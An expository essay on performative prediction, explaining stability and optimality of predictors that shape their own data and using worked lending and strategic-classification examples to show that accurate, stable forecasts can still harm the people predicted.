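# Why a prediction can be accurate and stable yet bad for the people it is about

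## How predictions change the outcomes they predict

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the outcome it is about. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses two examples to show the directions this influence can take. In the first, a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a certain video and shows it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. This prediction is self-fulfilling, because acting on it helps make it true. In the second, a traffic service forecasts a clear road, and the forecast is self-negating because drivers who believe it switch to that road and fill it up.

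Predictions about people often change the outcomes they predict, unlike a forecast of rain, which has no effect on the weather. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it describes statements such as "I apologize", because saying the words makes the apology. A bank that estimates a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Some US school districts predict which students will fail to graduate and then spend money on helping them, hoping to prove the prediction wrong.

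### The doubt of 1928 and the answer of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, used this contrast between natural and social events to attack economic forecasting. He published his argument in Austria in 1928, when forecasters such as the Harvard Economic Service were trying to predict the economy from statistical curves. His central claim, quoted in *Fortune Tellers*, Friedman's (2014) history of the early forecasters, was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes in his contest with Professor Moriarty. Each man guesses what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too, so the chain of guesses has no natural end. He thought the problem gets worse when more than two people are involved.

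Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave a formal reply in a 1954 paper on prices, and Herbert Simon gave another that year in a paper on election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which forecasters keep to themselves and which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, which people hear and react to. They asked when a public prediction can still come true.

Put the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p be the published prediction. The response function R gives the outcome that follows from publishing p:

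y = R(p)

A public prediction p is correct if p = R(p), where R(p) is the outcome that follows when p is published. If predictions and outcomes both range from 0 to 1 and R is continuous, at least one correct prediction exists. On a square graph with the prediction along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. R is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the prediction at that point comes true after publication.

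In the road example, let congestion range from 0 for empty to 1 for jammed. Suppose congestion reaches 0.9 after a forecast of 0, because many drivers choose the road, and only 0.1 after a forecast of 1, because most avoid it. If the response in between is a straight line, a forecast of p produces congestion of R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. A forecast of 0.5 then produces congestion of exactly 0.5, so a correct forecast exists even though the response is self-negating throughout.

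The argument requires R to be continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. It shows that a correct prediction exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and might never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. So the 1954 papers refuted Morgenstern's impossibility claim as a general principle but did not resolve most of the practical difficulty.

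### From one forecast to a predictive model

Morgenstern worried about a single forecast of the whole economy, whereas a bank's scoring model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, and these individual predictions influence the outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the question of how predictions change outcomes into machine learning for cases like the bank's. Most later work uses its vocabulary.

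Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers inside a predictor, and let z = (x, y) be one case: a person's features x and outcome y. The *loss* is the number that training makes small, usually a measure of error. A common choice, for a prediction p, is the squared loss:

ℓ(z; θ) = (y − p)²

Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of predictor θ on data D. Textbook machine learning treats D as fixed. Here it depends on the predictor in use, and the *distribution map* is the rule that links the two, giving the data a population produces once a given predictor is in use:

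θ ↦ D(θ)

The map does not specify why people respond, whether through higher interest rates, deliberate gaming or a change of route. In the basic version, the same predictor always produces the same data, regardless of what came before it. Several later papers drop this simplification.

The *performative risk* of a predictor is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

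The *performative optimum* is the predictor with the lowest performative risk of all those available:

θₒ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ))

A *stable point* is a predictor with the lowest loss on the data its own use produces:

θₛ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

The two definitions are nearly identical, but the optimum evaluates each candidate θ on the data that θ would produce, while the stable point evaluates every candidate on the same data, D(θₛ). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because no other predictor does better on the data it generates, although another might have a smaller loss once in use. Stability is therefore easy to check by collecting data under the current predictor, fitting again, and seeing whether another predictor does better on those data. Checking optimality, as Kehrenberg and colleagues stress, requires knowing how every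 other predictor would perform on the data it would itself produce.

*Retraining* means fitting the predictor again, round after round, to the data produced under its last version:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₖ))

A stable point is exactly a predictor that this procedure leaves unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin. The coin carries a visible mark x, either +1 or −1, and lands heads with probability ½ + μx + εθx. The forecast is ½ + θx, so μ is the part of the bias that exists without the forecast and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and θ starts at 0.2, the correct value if forecasts had no influence. The best fit to the data produced under θ is always μ + εθ, so repeated retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, approaching the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative optimum is μ/(1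 − 2ε), or about 0.333. When ε is zero, the stable point and the optimum both equal μ, the ordinary answer.

### When retraining settles down

The coin is well behaved. The general theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions, each with a constant attached.

- The loss is *strongly convex* in θ, with constant γ. It curves upward at least that steeply in every direction, so each dataset has one clear best predictor and moving away from it costs something.
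- The loss is *smooth*, with constant β. A small change in the data changes the slope of the loss, and hence the pull on the predictor, by at most β times as much.
- The distribution map has *sensitivity* ε. Moving the predictor by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance. The measure for the data is the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if both were piles of soil.

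If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point from any start, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round:

‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

The proof compares two predictors a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most εβd. Since the loss has curvature γ, the two refitted predictors are at most εβd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings them closer. This means the population's reaction to a change in the predictor must be weaker than the data's pull toward a single best answer. With a ratio of one half, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size.

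Under related conditions, the stable point is also within 2Lε/γ of the optimum, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. The choice between stability and optimality therefore matters less when predictions influence the data only weakly.

How often is influence weak and smooth? Not very, according to Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*. People tend to act on thresholds. A physician treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds some cut-off, so a tiny change in the score can flip the treatment and make the chance of illness jump. The distribution map then has a break in it, and no finite ε will do. Perdomo and colleagues give the simplest case, one forecast θ for everybody, with the outcome 0 whenever θ is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is less. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point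 exists. (This is the pencil jumping over the diagonal.)

When a prediction's influence is strong but continuous, stable points still exist but can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides et al., 2026) proves that finding one becomes PPAD-hard almost as soon as εβ/γ passes 1. This is as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, for which researchers don't expect an efficient method.

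Researchers have found several ways around these limits. *Partially Performative Prediction (2026)* covers the case where only part of the data responds to the predictor. If half of it does, the theorem holds at up to twice the sensitivity, although outside changes can move the stable point from round to round. Farina and Perdomo instead let the institution choose at random among several predictors. In the threshold example, the institution could toss a fair coin to decide whether to forecast 0.5 or 0.499. Half the outcomes are then 0 and half are 1, and the mixture's average squared loss is 0.2505, while the lowest loss any single forecast could achieve on those data is 0.25. For any convex loss, a mixture this close to stable exists however people react. An earlier paper by the same pair, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), showed how to reach such mixtures.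 The newer method needs exponentially fewer trial deployments, which matters to a platform that can launch a new model only a few dozen times a year.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps a single predictor and changes the training objective. In his example, the time people spend watching a video is a times its quality plus b times the platform's prediction, because the platform promotes whatever it expects people to watch. If b is 2, each round of plain retraining doubles the prediction's distance from the stable point. With a penalty of weight δ on large predictions, retraining converges whenever |b| < 1 + δ. With a = 1, b = 2 and δ = 4, the predictions settle at one third of quality, while actual watch time is five thirds of quality. The predictor ranks the videos correctly but underestimates every watch time by a factor of five.

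### Learning and steering

A predictor that shapes its own data can lower its loss in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate with a small piece of algebra. Let φ be the predictor now in use and θ a candidate to replace it. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket is the candidate's loss on the current data. Lowering it is *learning*, which means finding patterns that are already there. The bracket is the change in loss from moving the population from D(φ) to D(θ). Lowering that is *steering*, which means reducing the loss by changing the people or outcomes being predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner themselves call the identity a tautology, but it is useful for separating these two ways to lower the loss. A platform can lower its loss by learning what its users like or by pushing them toward tastes that serve its objective better.

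In the coin example, the stable point is θ = 0.25. There, the forecast for a coin marked +1 is 75% heads, heads come up 75% of the time, and the average squared loss is 0.1875. The optimum, θ = 0.333, forecasts 83% heads. On the old data this forecast is less accurate, with a loss of 0.1944. But using it raises the true frequency of heads to about 77%, and because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, the loss falls to 0.1833. Moving from the stable point to the optimum therefore adds 0.0069 to the loss through worse learning and subtracts 0.0111 through steering. A reader's comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly notes that a predictor scores better by being more accurate and also by making the outcome more predictable.

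Retraining fits each new model to the data from the last round, so it optimizes only for learning. The new model may still change the population a lot, but as a side effect. Minimizing performative risk also involves steering, which means choosing a model partly for how it will change the population. Steering isn't necessarily harmful. For example, a school district that predicts which students will drop out wants to change that outcome.

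### Calibration, discrimination and welfare

Performative risk is one number, and people who evaluate predictors usually look at others too. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the people given a risk of 30%, about 30% should have the outcome:

Pr(y = 1 | prediction = v) = v

A performative prediction is judged against the frequencies observed after people have acted on it. Whether it can be accurate by that standard is the modern form of the question Morgenstern raised, and the answer is now more general than the one given in 1954. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomize can always find predictions that match outcomes, on average and across a chosen collection of finer tests, to any desired precision. This holds even if people's response changes abruptly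 with the prediction, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the response in advance, only to observe what follows each prediction. In the threshold example, tossing a coin to choose between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.499 gives an average forecast of 0.4995 and an average outcome of 0.5.

*Discrimination* is how well a predictor ranks those who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one person who has the outcome and one who does not:

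AUC = Pr(the person with the outcome has the higher score)

with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Since only the order matters, dividing every score by five leaves the AUC exactly where it was, while calibration collapses. Hardt's penalized watch-time predictor has the same character, with a perfect ranking and the wrong levels.

*Welfare* is how well things go for the people predicted. If u(z; θ) measures how one person fares under predictor θ, then

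W(θ) = the average of u(z; θ) over D(θ)

This has the same form as performative risk, with u in place of the loss. Choosing u is difficult. It might be a borrower's later income, a patient's survival or a viewer's later verdict on an evening of videos, and each case has to state its measure. Maximizing accuracy alone still involves a choice. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that expected accuracy is itself an average over a population, so maximizing it amounts to adopting a welfare function in which a person's share of the social good is a correct prediction. The definitions of the stable point and the performative optimum include no other u unless someone writes it into the loss.

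## Why neither stability nor optimality measures welfare

The loss ℓ and the distribution map D(·) together determine every stable point and every performative optimum. Welfare also depends on u, which measures how one person fares. In the simplest setting, a prediction affects people only through what then happens to them, so u depends only on the case z and can be written w(z). Welfare W(θ) is then the average of w(z) over D(θ).

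The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The loss and the distribution map settle which predictors are stable and which are optimal.
2. The welfare a predictor produces depends on the distribution map and on w.
3. Nothing in either definition ties w to the loss.
4. So a stable or optimal predictor can sit anywhere on the welfare scale.

We can check this conclusion by replacing w with −w. The stable points and the optimum don't change, but the welfare ranking reverses, so the predictor that was best for people becomes the worst. We cannot detect this change from ℓ and D alone.

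This shows that stability and optimality are independent of welfare, which is a weaker claim than saying they conflict with it. A stable predictor may be very good for people. Flipping the sign of w also doesn't show that a stable or optimal predictor can be harmful under a sensible w, because the flipped w counts default as a gain for borrowers, and nobody believes that. Showing that harm requires an example with a plausible w that is fixed at the start.

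*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes performative risk as the loss the decision maker experiences when deploying a model. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses money and the borrower also ends up poorer, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that supervised learning does not typically model the harm to the borrower.

### One forecast for a group of borrowers

Suppose a bank gives everyone in a group the same forecast p of the probability of default, and charges an interest rate that rises with p. Higher rates are harder to pay, so the real default rate R(p) rises too. In this invented example,

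- R(p) = 0.08 + 0.2p for p up to 0.4
- R(p) = 3.6p − 1.28 for p between 0.4 and 0.6
- R(p) = 0.76 + 0.2p for p from 0.6 upwards

In the steep middle stretch, the interest rate becomes too high for most borrowers to cope with. We define welfare as the share of borrowers who repay, 1 − R(p). This ignores the burden of the interest itself, which also rises with p, so including it would only make high forecasts look worse.

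A borrower defaults with probability R(p), giving a squared error of (1 − p)², and otherwise repays, giving p². The performative risk is therefore

PR(p) = R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = R(p)(1 − 2p) + p²

The forecast with the lowest squared error is the default rate in the data, so each round of retraining replaces the forecast p with R(p), the default rate that p produces. Starting from 0.45, the forecasts go to 0.34, 0.148 and 0.110 and settle at 0.10, where 10% of borrowers default and the loss is 0.09. Starting from 0.55, they go to 0.70, 0.90 and 0.94 and settle at 0.95, where 95% default and the loss is 0.0475. Two end points are possible because the middle stretch of R has a slope of 3.6, while the convergence theorem requires a sensitivity below 1 for this loss.

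The optimum is p = 1, where the loss is 0.04. On the upper stretch, the loss is 0.76 − 1.32p + 0.6p², which falls all the way to p = 1. On the lower stretch, it is 0.08 + 0.04p + 0.6p², which is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 0.08. In the middle, it never drops below 0.18.

| Forecast p | Borrowers who default | Loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.08 | best for borrowers |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.09 | stable |
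| 0.49 | 49% | 0.25 | stable, but retraining moves away from it |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 | stable |
| 1 | 96% | 0.04 | performative optimum |

The forecast with the best score has the worst result for borrowers. The forecast that serves them best, p = 0, is neither stable nor optimal. It isn't even calibrated, because 8% of the group default after a forecast that nobody will. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. In this example, ranking forecasts by welfare also gives a different order from ranking them by stability or optimality.

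The split between learning and steering shows where the optimum's low loss comes from. Suppose the bank is at the 10% stable point and switches to p = 1, predicting that every borrower will default. On its current data, this forecast has a loss of 0.9, because nine borrowers in ten repay. But the bank then raises its interest rate in response to the forecast, 96% of borrowers default, and the loss falls to 0.04. Compared with the starting loss of 0.09, worse learning adds 0.81 and steering subtracts 0.86.

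Squared error can be low even when the outcome is bad for borrowers, because it treats default and repayment symmetrically. Swapping the two outcomes turns y into 1 − y and p into 1 − p, which leaves (y − p)² unchanged. A calibrated forecast of p has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is the same at 5% as at 95%. A bank can therefore lower its average squared error by making borrowers almost certain to default, just as it can by making them almost certain to repay, although the difference matters a great deal to the borrowers.

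No real bank would choose p = 1, because it would lose money lending to people who almost never repay. But profit is a different objective from accuracy. It also differs from the borrowers' welfare, and finding out how far those two overlap would take evidence from actual lending.

The usual checks would not catch the problem. Imagine two towns of equal size with identical borrowers, and suppose the bank starts at 0.45 in one and 0.55 in the other. After retraining, it forecasts 10% in the first town and 95% in the second. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the AUC across the two towns is about 0.93, which most auditors would call excellent. Yet the forecasts produced the entire difference between the two groups of borrowers. If the bank looked at data from either town alone, it would see no reason to change its model there.

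### Two results about loss alone

Two published results are easy to mistake for this example. Each shows that a stable predictor can have a very high loss, but loss doesn't measure how well people do.

Miller and colleagues prove that the only stable point of a problem can have the highest performative risk of all the available predictors. In their construction the data consist of a single value, z = εθ, and the loss is

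ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

Substituting εθ for z gives PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ. Suppose γ = β = 2, ε = 0.75, and θ can range from −1 to 1. The convergence condition ε < γ/β holds, so retraining shrinks θ by a quarter each round, toward the stable point at 0. But the performative risk is now −0.5θ², so the loss rises each round, from −0.5 at θ = 1 toward its maximum of 0 at the stable point. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the gap in risk between the stable point and the optimum grows from 0.5 to 50.

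This also limits the reassurance in the bound of Perdomo and colleagues, which places the stable point within 2Lε/γ of the optimum. In the example with θ between −1 and 1, that distance is 1.5, while the optima at −1 and 1 are only 1 away from the stable point. The bound is true but uninformative here, because every allowed value of θ satisfies it.

Perdomo reaches a similar conclusion through calibration. He considers an outcome that happens with probability p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most ½, and p − 0.01 when it is higher. No single forecast equals the probability it produces, so the forecaster has to randomize, as in the threshold example. Mixing ½ with a number very slightly above it gives almost perfect calibration, but the squared error is 0.25, as high as any predictor's. Forecasting 0 or 1 would give an error of 0.01. Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared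 error, predictions calibrated against a suitable set of tests are stable, so this predictor is stable even though its loss is 25 times what it needs to be.

Aiming for the optimum instead of stability is reasonable if the goal is accuracy, but an optimum can still be bad for people. Perdomo's construction has two optima. If the forecast is 0, the outcome happens 1% of the time, and if the forecast is 1, it happens 99% of the time. Both forecasts have a loss of exactly 0.01, so minimizing the loss gives no reason to choose one over the other, even though patients would be much better off with the first if the outcome is an illness.

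Stability has also become easy to reach. The stable mixtures in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* can come from any "no-regret" learner, meaning a procedure whose average loss over time comes close to that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight. If a learner can reach stability however people respond, its stability is weak evidence of how they fare.

### When higher accuracy costs people more

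The borrowers' example shows that the optimum can be bad for people. In strategic classification, a well-studied branch of the field, a theorem ties higher accuracy to a greater burden on the people being classified. An institution announces a rule for accepting applicants, and the applicants spend money or effort changing their features to get in. They might open extra credit lines to raise a credit score, for example. These changes make them look more qualified but don't improve their actual qualifications.

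Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the burden this places on people. Their *social burden* is the least effort or money a qualified applicant would have to spend to be sure of acceptance, averaged over all qualified applicants. They assume that looking better always takes more effort or money and looking worse takes none. Any rule is then equivalent to a threshold on an applicant's apparent probability of being qualified. If nobody altered their features, the most accurate threshold would be ½. Once people respond to the rule, the most accurate threshold is ½ or higher. Accuracy rises up to that point and falls beyond it, while the social burden never falls as the threshold rises. Any rule more accurate than the threshold of ½ therefore imposes a larger burden.

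In a hypothetical example, applicants' true probabilities of being qualified are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Acceptance raises an applicant's welfare by 1, and each 0.1 increase in their apparent probability lowers it by 0.5. Everyone whose true probability is up to 0.2 below the acceptance threshold will then raise their apparent probability enough to be accepted.

With the bar at 0.5, everyone whose true probability is at least 0.3 gets in, and the institution is right about 71% of applicants. Raising the bar to 0.7 admits only those at 0.5 or above and lifts accuracy to 75%, the highest possible. It also raises the social burden from 0.21 to 0.57. The institution now accepts the same people it would have accepted with a bar of 0.5 and no gaming, but everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 has to game their score to get in.

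The most accurate bar is the performative optimum, because it is the best rule once people's responses are included. It also imposes the largest burden of any bar in the range from one of the two bars to the other. Milli and colleagues argue that an institution that takes the burden into account would usually choose a bar inside that range.

The social burden counts only costs to qualified applicants and leaves out any benefit other people get from the institution's accuracy, though Milli and colleagues say most of their results also hold under alternative measures, such as the average utility of all applicants. The theorem assumes that people know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly, which Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) doubt in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*. If people did respond this way, scores would bunch just above every cut-off. Yelp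 rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, and an extra half star can bring in many customers, yet an earlier study found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding thresholds.

Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the standard assumption about how people respond with a broad class of alternatives in which nobody puts more effort into changing their features than acceptance is worth. If one further mild condition holds, the burden at the optimum is never larger under these alternatives than under the standard assumption. In their preferred model, people aim at a slightly wrong version of the rule, and the best bar is lower. The theorem therefore probably overstates the burden in practice, but by how much depends on how people actually respond, which can't be inferred from a low loss.

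### The objection that the loss can be anything

So far the loss has measured error, but the framework doesn't require that. Perdomo notes that ℓ could be −y, which favors predictors that make the outcome more common. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2023) compare two losses. With squared error, the optimal rule prioritizes accuracy, regardless of how good the outcomes are. With 1 − y, the prediction does not appear in the loss, and the goal is to bring about y = 1. One could also set ℓ = −w, and the performative optimum would then be, by definition, the predictor with the highest welfare. On this view, the third premise describes a badly chosen loss and is not an objection to the concepts of stability and optimality.

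The objection succeeds for optimality. But it also shows that optimality reflects welfare only if whoever chooses the loss has decided what is good for people and built that into the loss.

For stability it fails. If the loss depends only on what happens to people, then

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = −(the average of w(z) over D(φ))

and θ does not appear on the right. Once the data are in, every candidate predictor has the same loss on them. Every predictor therefore has the lowest loss on the data its own use produces, which makes every predictor stable. Retraining gives no guidance, because every possible next model ties for first place. In terms of the earlier split, there is nothing left to learn and the whole of the loss is a matter of steering. The convergence theorem no longer applies either, because the loss is flat in θ and strong convexity fails.

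In the borrowers' example, let the loss be y, so that each default counts as a loss of 1. If the bank forecasts p = 1, 96% of borrowers default and the average loss is 0.96. When the bank refits on these data, every forecast, including p = 0, has the same loss of 0.96 because the defaults have already happened. Refitting therefore gives the bank no reason to change its forecast, although using p = 0 would have cut the default rate to 8%.

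A compromise might seem to avoid this by keeping the squared error and adding a penalty for defaults:

ℓ = (y − p)² + λy

Even a small penalty changes the optimum. At p = 1 the performative risk is 0.04 + 0.96λ, and at p = 0 it is 0.08 + 0.08λ, so the optimum jumps from 96% default to 8% once λ exceeds 1/22, or about 0.045. No value of λ moves the stable points, because the penalty does not involve p and so has no effect when the bank refits the forecast to data it has already collected. A bank that adds the penalty and keeps retraining will still end up at 10% or 95% default.

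This matters because institutions usually retrain. To benefit from a welfare term in the loss, an institution needs to know how people would respond to predictors it hasn't yet used. Kim and Perdomo get that information from data in which the institution assigned decisions at random, and they show that a single model learned from such data can be used with many different losses.

### When accuracy and welfare agree

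The independence argument allows for cases where accuracy is exactly the right thing to maximize, and it is possible to say when. Suppose a person gains v from a correct prediction and also cares about the outcome itself, by an amount w(y). If v is the same for everyone, welfare is

W(θ) = v × (the share of correct predictions) + the average of w(y)

If the predictor does not affect the outcome, the last term is the same for every predictor. The most accurate predictor is then the best for people, provided that they gain from correct predictions and all gain equally. If people don't mind which outcome happens, this is true even when the predictor affects the outcome. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* describes the conditions on people's gains in more detail, including that everyone's gain has the same weight in the total.

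A rain forecast comes close to meeting all three conditions. It doesn't change the weather, and most people want it to be right for much the same reason. The gains from accuracy aren't quite equal, though, because a farmer with hay in the field has more to lose from a wrong forecast than someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

Even when predictions influence nothing, maximizing accuracy can produce arbitrarily bad welfare if some people gain more from a correct prediction than others, as Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026) show in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*. Suppose the bank, or a clinic, has to choose between one rule that is right only about 90 people and another that is right only about the other 10. If the 90 each gain 1 from a correct prediction and the 10 each gain 100, the first rule has 90% accuracy and total welfare of 90, while the second has 10%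 accuracy and total welfare of 1,000. The gap grows without limit as the 10 people's gain increases. Sadi and colleagues add that an institution can't simply ask people how much they value a correct prediction, because everyone would have an incentive to exaggerate.

Weak influence is reassuring for a different reason. When predictions barely affect outcomes, the choice of predictor can't help or harm people much through those outcomes. Specifically, if w changes by at most K for each unit of change in the data, and the distribution map has sensitivity ε, then the welfare produced by two predictors differs by at most Kε times the distance between them.

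Accuracy and welfare can also agree when predictions change outcomes. If we remove the breaking point from the borrowers' example, R(p) = 0.08 + 0.2p for every forecast, and the only stable point is at 10% default. The performative optimum is p = 0, with a loss of 0.08 and a default rate of 8%, and no other forecast is better for borrowers. Steering helps them because lowering the interest rate makes repayment both more common and easier to predict, and the bank can no longer make default nearly certain.

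## Lending: the bank's loss and the borrower's gain

A credit model can affect borrowers in three ways. If the bank charges more interest to people with a high predicted risk, the higher payments make them more likely to default. If the bank approves a loan and the borrower fails to repay it, the default damages the borrower's credit record and makes later loans harder to get. Applicants who know roughly what the bank looks for may also spend money or effort on looking creditworthy. When one of these effects helps the bank, it can either help or hurt the borrower, often depending on a few numbers.

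### How much a higher interest rate raises default

The effect of interest rates on default is hard to measure because banks charge higher rates to people they already consider risky. People who accept an expensive loan may also be in worse trouble than those who turn it down. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, handled both problems with 58,000 letters to former clients of a large South African lender. Each letter advertised a randomly chosen interest rate, and people who accepted it learned only afterwards the rate they would actually pay, which was also random. Among people who accepted the same advertised rate, any difference in default between those paying high and low rates must come from the rate they paid or from chance.

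*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger trial in Mexico. A bank randomly assigned 144,000 holders of one credit card to annual interest rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% for 26 months. About 19% of cardholders defaulted in that time. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by only 2.5 percentage points, while regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted 8.6 on average. The lower rate had no effect on defaults among the newest cardholders, who defaulted about twice as often as those who had held the card for at least two years.

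Losing a formal job raised default by 7.6 points over 18 months, seven times the effect of the 30-point change in interest over the same period. Castellanos and colleagues explain the difference by the amount of money involved, since a job loss takes away far more than a higher card rate does. Having 1,000 pesos less over 18 months raised default by roughly 0.4 or 0.5 points, whatever the cause.

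In the steep part of the invented default example, raising the forecast by one point raised default by 3.6 points. Nothing in the Mexican results is close to that. On average, one extra point of interest raised default by about 0.08 points. A bank that added 2 points of interest for each extra point of predicted default would therefore raise actual default by about 0.17 points, and retraining would converge quickly. The slope would reach 1, where convergence is no longer guaranteed, only if the bank added 12 points of interest for each point of predicted default. Some borrowers may react much more strongly than the average, and a mortgage takes a larger share of income than a card. But for cards like this one, a spiral of rising rates and rising defaults looks unlikely.

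### The bank's break-even point and the borrower's

The decision to lend at all can matter more than the price. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of that decision, which later work has extended. An applicant with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x). The bank's expected profit from lending to that applicant is

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

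where u₊ is the profit on a repaid loan and u₋, a negative number, is the loss on a default. The expected change in the borrower's credit score has the same form:

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

A borrower's credit score rises by c₊ points if they repay and falls by c₋ points if they default. The credit score is the measure of welfare in this model, and the scores of people who don't get a loan stay the same on average.

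Suppose a bank gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults. If a borrower repays with probability ρ, the bank's expected profit is ρ − 4(1 − ρ), which is positive only when ρ is above 80%. If the borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, the borrower's expected change is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), which is positive when ρ is above about 67%. The bank therefore refuses everyone between 67% and 80%, although a loan would help them on average. A bank that loses only 1 on a default lends to everyone above 50%, so borrowers between 50% and 67% get loans that hurt them on average.

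| Chance of repaying | Bank that loses 4 on default | Lender that loses 1 on default | Borrower's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.00 | +0.20 | −15 points |
| 75% | −0.25 | +0.50 | +19 points |
| 90% | +0.50 | +0.80 | +53 points |

Liu and colleagues measure the effect on a group by averaging Δ(x) over everyone in it, counting zero for people who don't get a loan. Their *outcome curve* plots this average against the share of the group that gets loans, assuming the bank lends to the people with the highest scores first. The curve rises while the bank is lending to people who will probably repay. It peaks when the next borrower would neither gain nor lose, and then falls, possibly below zero. Lending causes *active harm* to a group if its average score goes down. It causes *relative harm* if the average score ends up lower than it would under a bank that simply maximized profit.

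Suppose a group's repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a bank lends to the top share b of the group, the average score changes by 75b − 112.5b² points. The gain is largest, at 12.5 points, when a third of the group gets loans. The average falls, which is active harm, only when more than two thirds get them. The bank that loses 4 on a default lends to the top 20% and raises the average by 10.5 points. The lender that loses only 1 lends to the top half and raises the average by 9.4 points. This lender causes no active harm, but about a sixth of the group would on average have been better off without a loan.

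Active harm also depends on the group's makeup. If everyone in it had a 60% chance of repaying, the same lender would approve them all and lower their average credit score by 15 points.

### When the pursuit of profit protects borrowers

Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximizing bank never causes active harm if every loan that is profitable for it also raises the borrower's expected score. Such a bank lends only where u(x) is positive, so Δ(x) is positive for everyone who gets a loan and zero for everyone else, and the average can't be negative. In the linear model, the condition holds when the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower. The numbers above meet this condition, since the bank's ratio is 4 to 1 and the borrower's is 2 to 1.

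The condition is plausible for an ordinary bank, which loses the amount it lent if the borrower defaults and earns only the interest if the borrower repays. By trying to avoid losses, the bank avoids lending to the people a loan would hurt most, even if it doesn't care about borrowers or collect any data about how they fare. But it also refuses some people whom a loan would help.

The condition can fail if the lender has less to lose. Collateral reduces the loss on a default, and so does a guarantee from a third party. Repeat lending has a similar effect. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, studied a Nigerian phone lender that charged 15% to 22% for loans of about a month. At 20%, a single default costs as much as five repaid loans earn. But a customer who repays six loans of the same size and defaults on the seventh still leaves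 the lender with a profit, before its other costs, and leaves the customer with a default. In the Nigerian sample, 7% of loans ended in default, while 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. (The lender raised the loan size as people repaid, so a late default was also a more expensive one.)

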